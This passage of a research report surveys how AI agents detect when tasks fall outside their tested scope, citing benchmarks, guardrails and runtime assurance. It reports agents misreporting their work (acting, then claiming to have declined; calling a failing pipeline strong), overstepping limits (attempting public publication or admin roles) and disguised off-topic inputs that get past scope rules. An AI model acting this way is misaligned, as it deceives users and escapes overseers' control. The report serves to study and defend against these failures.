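With a threshold of 0.7, for example, the list contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A single answer on the list suggests the system can proceed, while several answers, or none, are a reason to pass the question on.

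The guarantee is that the list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. It holds because the new question's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model doesn't have to be accurate, since a poor model simply produces longer lists. But the new question must come from the same source as the old ones, or more precisely, shuffling them all together must not change their probabilities. Statisticians call this exchangeability. (They also call the share of lists that contain the right answer "coverage", which is different from the share of cases a system handles. "Hit rate" avoids the confusion.)

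Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average hit rate. If 2% of invoices are handwritten, a system could have a hit rate of 92% on printed invoices and 0% on handwritten ones and still meet its 90% target.

The guarantee can fail when the subject changes. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) set the threshold on exam questions from one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. They used 16 open models, most of them now old. Every model had pairs with a hit rate well below the 90% target, and for several models more than half of the pairs missed it. Giving more weight to the questions from the first subject that most resembled the new subject raised the typical hit rate for every model, but made the lists somewhat longer. This method requires a batch of questions from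 the new subject, though not their answers, so it can't help with a single unexpected request.

The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same and only the model's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied two settings that operators often adjust: temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its top answer, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

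Changing the temperature can change which answers are listed. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to a wrong answer and 30% to the right one, just enough for the right one to be listed. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 84% and 16%. The right answer is then no longer listed, although neither the question nor the trained model has changed.

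On a hard multiple-choice test, eight small models had an average hit rate of 90.2% when the developer's settings matched those in use and 63.9% when they didn't, with a worst case of 50.8%. In other combinations of model and test, the hit rate fell only slightly or exceeded the target. A developer can protect against this loss by calculating a threshold for every permitted setting and using the highest, but this makes the answer lists longer. A detector that checks only inputs would miss the problem, because every input is familiar.

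Both studies used tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. Writing software has no such list, so applying conformal prediction to a coding agent's work requires a different error score and new tests.

### Staying within an assigned purpose

A general language model has seen text on almost every subject, so a request can be familiar to the model but outside its assigned job. The largest experiment on this, *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), tested 20 open-weight models in the roles of 21 specialized agents, such as a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. The researchers wrote instructions for each agent covering what it should do, what it should refuse, and how to redirect people. They then asked each model more than 220,000 questions in English, Chinese and Hindi.

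Some questions were within the agent's purpose, and others were exam questions on unrelated subjects. The rest were the same exam questions, which another model had reworded to look like part of the agent's job. An automated check found that about 98.6% of the reworded questions kept their original content.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of in-scope questions accepted and the average of the two refusal rates. A model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero. The table shows English results for five of the open models and three closed ones.

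| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 78 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 54 |
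| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 24 |

The main comparison covered 12 models, a larger and a smaller one from each of six open families. Disguising the inputs cut their average refusal rate from 70% to 26%. The rate hardly fell for two of the closed models, so the weakness is not inherent in language models. All of these models have since had successors.

Answering an off-topic exam question is usually harmless, and the answer may well be correct. Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that can't refuse obvious off-topic questions is unlikely to follow more complicated restrictions, which is plausible, but the test doesn't measure it. The disguised questions are also a form of attack, so the rate at which agents refuse them is a poor estimate of what happens when ordinary customers ask off-topic questions.

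Accepting one off-topic question can make a model more likely to accept another. In a follow-up experiment with a human resources assistant, the researchers first gave each model a disguised off-topic question that it was likely to accept, then a second off-topic question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate on the second question fell from 99.6% to 53.0% when the question was plain, and from 68.9% to 2.8% when it was disguised. Detection rates measured on single questions may therefore overstate how well an agent keeps to its purpose in a long conversation.

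#### Two additions to the prompt

Lei and colleagues added a short instruction after each user's question. One version told the model to forget the text above, focus on its original instructions and then respond. With this instruction, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of legitimate ones.

The same sentence made some other models reject many more legitimate questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 93.8% of disguised questions, up from 37.3%, but accepted only 56.6% of legitimate ones, down from 96.7%. Mistral's acceptance rate rose in English but fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi.

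The other version asked the model to rewrite the question in its simplest form before answering, which removes some of the disguise. This raised GPT-5's refusal rate for disguised questions from 63.4% to 74.5%, and the model still accepted almost as many legitimate questions. But it lowered Gemma-3 (27B)'s refusal rate for plain off-topic questions from 94.2% to 63.8%. A developer would have to test either addition on its own model, in every language the model supports.

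Reasoning before answering made Qwen-3 (32B) refuse fewer plain off-topic questions (37.9%, down from 96.5%) but made Qwen-3 (30B) refuse more disguised ones (93.1%, up from 24.0%).

#### Reading scope from internal activity

A model's internal activity might reveal that a request is out of scope even when its answer doesn't. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson tested this in May 2026 on two small open models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B.

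The detector uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate the activity in each layer of a model into a few active features out of about 16,000. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as company acquisitions. For each text, the detector keeps the ten strongest features in each layer. It learns from in-scope examples alone which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. It then gives a new text a high score if the text's transitions between features are unusual.

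The researchers compared the detector with a method that adapts a copy of the model to the in-scope texts, then measures how much more probable a new text is under the copy than under the original. The table gives results for the 2B model. The false alarm rate is the share of in-scope texts a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the out-of-scope ones.

| In scope | Out of scope | AUC, internal activity | AUC, adapted copy | False alarms, internal activity | False alarms, adapted copy |
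|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short movie-review extracts | 0.98 | 1.00 | 11% | 0.3% |
| Newsgroup posts | Full movie reviews | 0.92 | 1.00 | 62% | 0.7% |
| One news topic | Three other news topics | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 | 3–51% | 67–80% |
| 150 kinds of customer request | Other requests | 0.74 | 0.87 | 83% | 56% |

Internal activity was clearly better at separating news topics, but the adapted copy did better when the texts were very different. Neither method was usable on the customer requests, the test closest to a real support agent's work. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute their method's failure there to features too coarse to separate so many narrow tasks. The larger model did better, with an AUC of 0.84 and 48% false alarms.

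Some of the errors on news topics are disagreements about where the boundary between topics lies. A detector trained on business news accepted a report of Intel's higher profits, which the dataset labels as science and technology. Most editors would probably accept it as business news too. No detector can classify such cases correctly when the people who define the scope haven't decided where they belong.

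### Agents that should stop or ask

An agent may have to inspect its environment before it can tell that a task is impossible or unsafe. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents then stop, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should complete one and decline or ask for clarification on the other. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version where the agent should stop, the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

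An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. Of 17 models, the two best passed fewer than 60% of the pairs, in very different ways:

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should stop | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
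| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Agents were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67% of pairs on average. They were worst with conflicting evidence, as in the policy example, passing 28%. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as sending money, than with tasks that only required a report.

When the problem became visible only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the evidence to the agent. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left a real traveler with no flight. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent took the critical action and then told the user it had declined, so a user who believed it would not know there was anything to undo.

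Liu and colleagues tested models that predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. We can't confidently predict how newer models would perform from their results, because the trend across generations differed by model family. In the study, later Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than earlier ones, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting and worse at stopping.

#### Asking for missing information

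An agent sometimes doesn't need to stop, because a person could supply the information it lacks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several pieces of essential information in each of 300 coding and database tasks. One database task, for example, requires a count of "quick" pit stops but doesn't define "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those about the missing or obscured information. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

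| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Coding, full information | Coding, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The drop is large partly because an agent must resolve every gap to succeed, and tasks have nearly four on average. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in only 14% of attempts, and would succeed at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. This is close to its actual success rate of 39.3%, which is therefore compatible with the model noticing most of what is missing. The GPT models had a more basic problem, since they resolved only 14% to 27% of the gaps.

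Agents can't find most gaps in the information they need by checking the request at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of the database task, it found 11% of the gaps. Agents therefore have to keep checking for missing information as they work.

Training can improve this judgment. Rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions and finding more of the gaps improved both its questions and its success rate, including on the kind of task it had not trained on.

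An agent could also ask a stronger model for help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a method in which a weaker model keeps updating its estimate of its chance of success and hands over the task when the expected benefit of doing so outweighs the drawbacks. This works only if the estimate is accurate. For example, if handing over is worthwhile whenever the risk of failure exceeds 10%, a model that estimates its risk at 4% when it is really 20% will not hand over. The method worked as predicted in simulations, but it is not yet known whether the signals from current language models are accurate enough.

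### No detector for everything

Better engineering could improve many of these results, but there is a mathematical limit. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm that learns only from familiar examples is guaranteed to approach the lowest possible error rate for every kind of unfamiliar input and every frequency at which such inputs might occur.

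The main difficulty is that in-scope and out-of-scope inputs can overlap. Suppose some forged invoices look exactly like genuine ones, and let *a* be the share of forgeries among these identical invoices. Accepting them all gives an error rate of *a* and flagging them all gives 1 − *a*, so it is best to accept them if *a* is below one half and flag them if it is above. But the training examples include no forgeries, so they can't be used to estimate *a*.

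The same problem is visible in the formula for a detector's error rate:

error rate = (1 − *a*) × false alarm rate + *a* × miss rate

Any one detector's error rate changes linearly as *a* goes from 0 to 1. The lowest possible error rate rises until *a* reaches one half and then falls. A straight line can't match this rise and fall, so whichever detector the algorithm chooses will be far from the best for some value of *a*.

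Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection can be impossible. A finite set of examples leaves gaps, and a new input in a gap could be a familiar kind that the examples missed or something new. Fang and colleagues proved this limit for detectors of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that allowing detectors of any complexity, and as many examples as each case needs, does not remove it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the earlier paper, proved similar limits for AUC, so ranking inputs instead of setting a threshold does not avoid them.

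These worst-case results rule out a universal guarantee, but a detector can still work well on the unfamiliar inputs that a particular system receives.

Detection becomes learnable if more is known about the unfamiliar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri give a simple method for cases where every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance from every familiar one. The detector accepts anything within that distance of a familiar example it has seen and flags everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects examples. They also prove that detection is possible without a minimum distance if the two kinds of input do not overlap and the probability of at least one kind varies smoothly from one input to the next.

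Fang and colleagues likewise found that detection of unfamiliar images is learnable when they clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. This fits the experiments, in which detectors could tell newsgroup posts from movie reviews but performed poorly on similar kinds of customer request.

A developer can list the ways it expects inputs to fall outside the operating envelope, choose a detector for them, and test it on examples of each. The resulting detection rate is itself conditioned on an envelope, because it holds only for the kinds of out-of-envelope input tested.

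### When exits are rare, most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if few tasks lie outside the envelope. Suppose 2% of an agent's tasks are outside, and its detector catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 tasks:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Inside the envelope | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
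| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 6.5% of all tasks, but only about one in four flags (160 of 650) marks a real exit. The 40 exits it misses make up 0.4% of all tasks.

Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would greatly increase the share of flags that are real, to 62% of 258 flags. That share also depends on how many tasks fall outside the operating envelope. If 10% did, 64% of the original detector's flags would be real. An experiment in which half the tasks are outside, as in AgentAbstain, can therefore make a detector's flags look far more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use.

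If 2% of requests were out of scope, some of the detectors described above would be impractical. Mistral (24B) refused almost every plain off-topic question in English, but also 27% of legitimate ones, so about 93% of its refusals would be mistakes. The internal-activity detector for customer requests would flag about 8,400 of 10,000 requests to catch 190 of the 200 out-of-scope ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, about 91% of refusals would be correct, but that estimate is fragile because it rests on roughly two wrong refusals among 1,050 legitimate questions.

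False alarms can also cause failures. In the earlier invoice example, 2% of invoices are handwritten and lie outside the system's envelope. If the clerk handles every invoice this detector flags and makes a mistake on 1 in 1,000 of either kind, failures fall from 2.98 to 1.98 per 10,000 invoices. A perfect detector would reduce them to 1.18. Of the 0.80 difference, about 0.44 comes from printed invoices that the detector sent to the clerk, who is less accurate on them than the system. The rest comes from the 40 handwritten invoices the detector missed.

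The 80% detection rate is also an average. Suppose the 200 invoices outside the envelope were instead 160 handwritten invoices and 40 in a foreign currency. A detector that caught all the handwritten invoices but none of the foreign-currency ones would still detect 80% of the total, yet it would never alert a customer whose invoices were all in a foreign currency.

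## How an AI agent can check its envelope and what it should do at the edge

An AI agent needs a written record of the tests that define its validated envelope, and something has to compare that record with each task. The agent can't work out the envelope by reasoning about the task, because the envelope depends on which tests people ran, and neither the task nor the model's training normally includes a list of them.

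Agents are also poor at judging whether they have succeeded. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 coding tasks. A second agent running on the same model reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. The AUC in the table measures how well these estimates separated correct solutions from incorrect ones (0.5 is chance).

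| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUC, ordinary review | AUC, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The confidence estimates were much too high and hardly separated good solutions from bad ones. Estimates made partway through the work were little better. Confidence fell in 97% of the Claude runs and 71% of the GPT runs, but by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates. It also seemed to help Gemini and Claude tell good solutions from bad, although with only 100 tasks that could be chance.

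A standard statistical correction brought GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates almost exactly into line with its actual success rate, but did not make the model better at identifying failures. The correction requires a record of past results, which the agent did not have.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also reports overconfidence, but finds that models are better than chance at telling which tasks they can do, so an agent's doubts are worth some attention as a warning sign. Newer models may judge their own abilities better, but they still could not learn from that what their developers had tested.

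### A record for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The table shows what its record might contain.

| Condition | Tested range | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Late, damaged or wrong items; no fraud claims or legal threats | Judgment |
| Tools and permissions | Read orders and refund the original card; no account changes | Code |
| Language | English (3,000 test cases) and Spanish (300) | Mostly code; judgment for mixed-language messages |
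| Data sources | Order database, delivery tracking, customer photos, June refund policy | Code for the source and version; judgment for whether a photo is genuine |
| Length of run | Up to 15 customer messages and 30 tool calls | Code |
| Stakes | Up to $50 per order and $1,000 a day in total | Code |
| Version | One model version, with its instructions and settings | Code |

A separate program can check the code conditions before every tool call. A second model or a person has to check the others, and a second model will make the same kinds of errors as the detectors in the previous section.

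The record should include the number of test cases for each condition because the evidence can be much stronger for some conditions than for others. If the agent had no serious failures in testing, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the serious failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for English but only 1 in 100 for Spanish. A combination of conditions can also be untested even though the table lists each one separately. If every Spanish test conversation was short, for example, long Spanish conversations are untested.

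Even an ordinary condition such as language can matter a great deal. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* includes two records of this kind. One covers a coding agent that may propose changes to a company's software but may not merge them. That record's claim expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. The proposed format also gives the source of each entry: a measurement, the system's configuration, a document, an owner's statement, or no source. This can expose conflicts, such as a policy that allows an agent only to read data when its credentials also let it write. The proposal is a working draft, and its authors have not yet compiled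 profiles for real deployments.

*Grading the Graders* (2026), a paper on software that checks language models' reasoning, adds that someone must declare the domain in advance, as a condition that a program can check on the input. A description of where the system did well, written afterwards, does not qualify. The shop should also test cases just over the boundary, such as a request for $50.01 or a message in Portuguese, to see whether the checks stop them.

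### The agent operational envelope and its certificate

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a more formal record, the agent operational envelope. It has five elements, shown here with their example of an agent that looks for money laundering:

- permissions (it may flag transactions, file reports and escalate cases, but not approve loans or make trades);
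- domain scope (money laundering, identity checks and sanctions);
- safety properties, which must hold in every run (it never tells customers that it has reported them);
- governance constraints (the financial regulations that apply);
- autonomy level, from L0, where a person approves every action, to L3, where the agent acts alone and reports afterwards (this agent is at L2, so it acts within its limits and escalates when unsure).

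A run complies if, at every step, the action is permitted, the subject is in scope, and all safety and governance rules hold. None of the five elements covers language or run length, so a run could comply and still be unlike anything in the tests.

The certificate partly fills this gap. It contains the envelope, test scenarios, results, verdict and date, and a digital signature ties it to one version of the agent's code, its model and the structured description of the industry's rules. Changing any of these three voids the certificate. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's approval, and one that passes less than 80% is blocked.

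A pass rate alone is a weak criterion. If sanctions cases made up 4% of the scenarios, an agent could fail all of them and still be approved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* avoids this with "floors", minimum safety conditions that an agent must meet however good its average is.

Tuan and Sanyal tested only one part of their proposal, the automatic writing of test scenarios. They had a language model write 1,800 scenarios, then checked them against 125 legal requirements. The scenarios covered 48% of the requirements when the model was given the structured description of the industry's rules, and 33% when it combined invented customer types with kinds of situation. When it was given only the agent's role and industry, they covered 41%, which was not statistically distinguishable from 48%. All three figures are far below the 95% coverage that the certificate requires. The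 structured description also did not help the scenarios expose deliberately planted faults, and no agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark. The case for the certificate therefore rests almost entirely on arguments about its design. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

### Rules that ordinary code can enforce

The evidence for rule-based guardrails is much better. These are ordinary code that checks an agent's action before it takes effect, for example by holding any refund above $50 until a person approves it. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 rules for an airline service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and that simple checks were enough for 88 of those. A language model wrote the medical rules, so they may differ from a real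 hospital's.

The researchers then ran the agents with and without guardrails, including the rules in the agents' instructions in both cases. Without guardrails, the same code recorded violations but did not block them.

| Agent | Model | Runs that broke a rule, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
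| Airline service | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, violations of these rules fell to zero because the code rejects every action that would break one. More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without guardrails. The improvement was statistically clear for the car and medical assistants, but could be due to chance for the airline agent. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can look for a permitted way to finish.

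Code could not enforce the other 33 rules, which covered things like tone, invented facts, the order of steps and common sense. Under one rule, the airline agent could not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. A programmer could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but that would also block it for a customer who asks for "money back for the delay".

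A guardrail on permissions does not check whether a case resembles the ones the agent was tested on. A $40 refund requested in Thai passes the $50 check even if the agent was tested only in other languages, so the shop needs a separate check for language.

### Runtime assurance

Aviation engineers had a similar problem with controllers too complex to verify fully. Their solution, runtime assurance, runs the complex controller alongside a monitor. If the aircraft approaches a limit, a simpler, verified controller takes over. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a second controller based on the older 747's control laws.

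The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic system then leveled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

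A monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. The car is safe only while the backup, in this case hard braking, can still stop it in time.

The same applies to the refund agent if its payments take time to settle. Suppose the monitor counts only settled refunds, and ten refunds of up to $50 each may be in progress at once. To keep the day's total within $1,000, the monitor must stop new refunds when the settled ones reach $500.

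Several recent proposals apply this design to AI agents. In *GURU* (2026), language model agents do the main work, validated conventional software is the fallback, and a rules engine chooses between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a learned controller should keep its authority only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold. For the shop, the fallback could be a fixed procedure that refunds undelivered orders under $50 and sends everything else to staff.

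Aviation's record is strong evidence that the method works in aircraft, but the case for using it with language model agents is still mainly a design argument. Engineers can calculate when an aircraft must pull up from its measured height and speed, but nobody has an equivalent formula for when a conversation is about to turn into a fraud claim. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the safety guarantee fails if the real system differs significantly from the model engineers used to design the monitor.

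### From a quick lookup to a safe stop

An agent that may be outside its envelope has five main responses, roughly in order of increasing time and effort, though the order can change with the task.

An agent that is unsure whether a request falls within its envelope can first gather information. A complaint that "my order is wrong" may turn out to concern an ordinary late delivery. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives a rule for a single optional search. The agent should search if its expected accuracy afterwards, multiplied by a discount factor for the delay, is higher than its accuracy if it answers at once. If a search would raise accuracy to 95% and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted accuracy is 85.5%, so the agent should search if it would be right 80% of the time without searching, but not if it would be right 90% of the time.

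Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the shop's records and, if it is there, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. No search will help if the problem is that nobody tested the agent in the customer's language.

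The agent can also narrow the task, for example by refunding a late item and leaving a disputed one to staff. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes a design argument for narrowing as a formal response, in which software restricts the agent's plan to the part still within its operational design domain. The agent must not use narrowing to get around the limits, for example by splitting a $90 refund into two of $45, so the shop's limit applies to the whole order.

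The third response is to ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that asking people for facts they may not know uses up their patience without settling anything. A customer can tell the agent which item arrived broken, but not what the shop has tested, since only the shop knows that.

Experiments, mostly simulations, support having agents ask questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the burden on the user. In four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied several agents that share one busy person. Accounting for how the agents' questions delay one another cut average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules in 864 simulated cases.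 They also found that an agent with other work can benefit from asking earlier, because it can keep working while it waits. Their model assumes that the person always answers correctly.

If asking a question isn't enough, the agent can hand over the task. *ReDAct* (2026) describes a small model that passes a step to a larger one when its uncertainty is high. The larger model needs its own test record, because the small model's tests do not cover it. For a handover to a person, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long the person takes to gain competent control, what information reaches them, and what the agent does in the meantime.

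The last response is a safe stop. The refund agent would stop making payments, save the conversation, and tell the customer that a member of staff will reply.

### A rule for deciding when to ask

Whether to ask depends on the expected loss from going ahead:

expected loss = chance of being outside × chance of failure there × harm from a failure

Suppose there is a 25% chance that a task is outside the envelope, and the agent fails on 1 in 100 such tasks. If a failure is 10,000 times as bad as stopping to ask a question, the expected harm from proceeding is 0.25 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 25 times the harm from asking, so the agent should ask. If a failure is only 100 times as bad, the expected harm from proceeding is a quarter of the harm from asking, and the agent should proceed. The two options are equally good when a failure is 400 times as bad as asking.

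*PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that help people with tasks, has an equivalent rule. The robot should ask when the estimated chance that a question is needed exceeds the burden of asking divided by the harm from an error. In the example, the chance of an error is 0.25%. The agent should therefore ask if the harm is 10,000 times the burden of asking, which makes the threshold 0.01%, but not if it is 100 times, which makes the threshold 1%.

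The hard part of this calculation is finding good inputs. A detector's past results can supply the first, the chance that a flag marks a real exit. In the previous section's example, about one flag in four did, which gives the 25%. The failure rate outside the envelope is harder to estimate because, by definition, nobody has tested the agent there. If it were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the agent should ask even when the harm is only 100 times the cost of asking. The agent's own estimate is a poor substitute for testing, since overconfidence makes it ask too seldom. The shop should therefore set a cautiously high failure rate in advance and forbid actions whose harm it could not accept.

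The rule also assumes that the person who answers will prevent the failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives a more general version, in which the agent defers only when its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the loss from asking.

### Drift, side effects and dangerous stops

A long task can drift out of the envelope without any single step looking like an exit. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent on a long machine learning project that declared its pipeline "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. Such agents tended to commit to a method early and blame poor results on settings or training time rather than the method. A separate program could compare the task with the original request and the record at fixed intervals, and before any action that is hard to reverse. It should also keep running totals,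 because twenty-one refunds of $49 are each within the $50 limit but together exceed the daily limit. These remedies are sensible design, but the *ResearchGym* results show only the problem, not whether the remedies work.

An agent can also leave its envelope through its own actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples from inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the coding agent tried to publish the report on a public site. Another time, it was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic check blocked both actions. Changing permissions is especially serious because it can remove the limits on later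 steps, so the agent should not be able to edit its record, its credentials or the program that checks them.

Stopping can cause harm. The F-16's backup controller pulls up because an aircraft can't stop in the air, and a driverless car that enters a closed freeway lane can't safely stop anywhere it likes. In software, the danger is usually a half-finished job. If the refund agent cancels a replacement order and then stops before returning the money, the customer gets neither the replacement nor the refund. The shop can reduce this risk by having the agent check everything before its first irreversible action, and by testing whether staff can undo or complete each step, though this too is a design argument.

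### People who approve every request

Asking a person for approval helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the company ran an experiment in which it replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check that uses a model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

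These figures come from the company that sells the product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The automatic check also let 116 dangerous commands through, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

An inattentive reviewer can change whether the decision rule favors asking. In the first example, the expected loss was 25 times the cost of asking. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of failures, asking prevents a loss of 3.4 times its cost, so it is still worthwhile. At 5%, it prevents only 1.25 times its cost. If the harm were 1,000 times the cost of asking instead of 10,000, asking would be worthwhile with a perfect reviewer but not with either of these two. In that case, the agent should use a better check or stop.

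Rules that users set in advance do not necessarily stop an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked to do. In this group, 148 of the unrequested actions went through, or about 60%, and people had approved 133 of them. When people instead reviewed every action individually, about 40% of the unrequested actions went through.

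In Yan's study, people who reviewed every action did at least as well as an automatic reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers did worse. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, so they may have had less time to grow careless, though the tasks and the automatic reviewers also differed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this kind of fatigue, without studying real reviewers, and finds that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make the outcome less safe.

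Asking reviewers fewer, larger questions may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although people may find more to dispute in a plan. The shop could also test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong proposal, blocking it before it takes effect, and counting how often reviewers notice. If the logs show that reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the shop should classify the agent as working without step-by-step approval, even if its settings require that approval.

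## How readers take safety claims, and how to report the conditions

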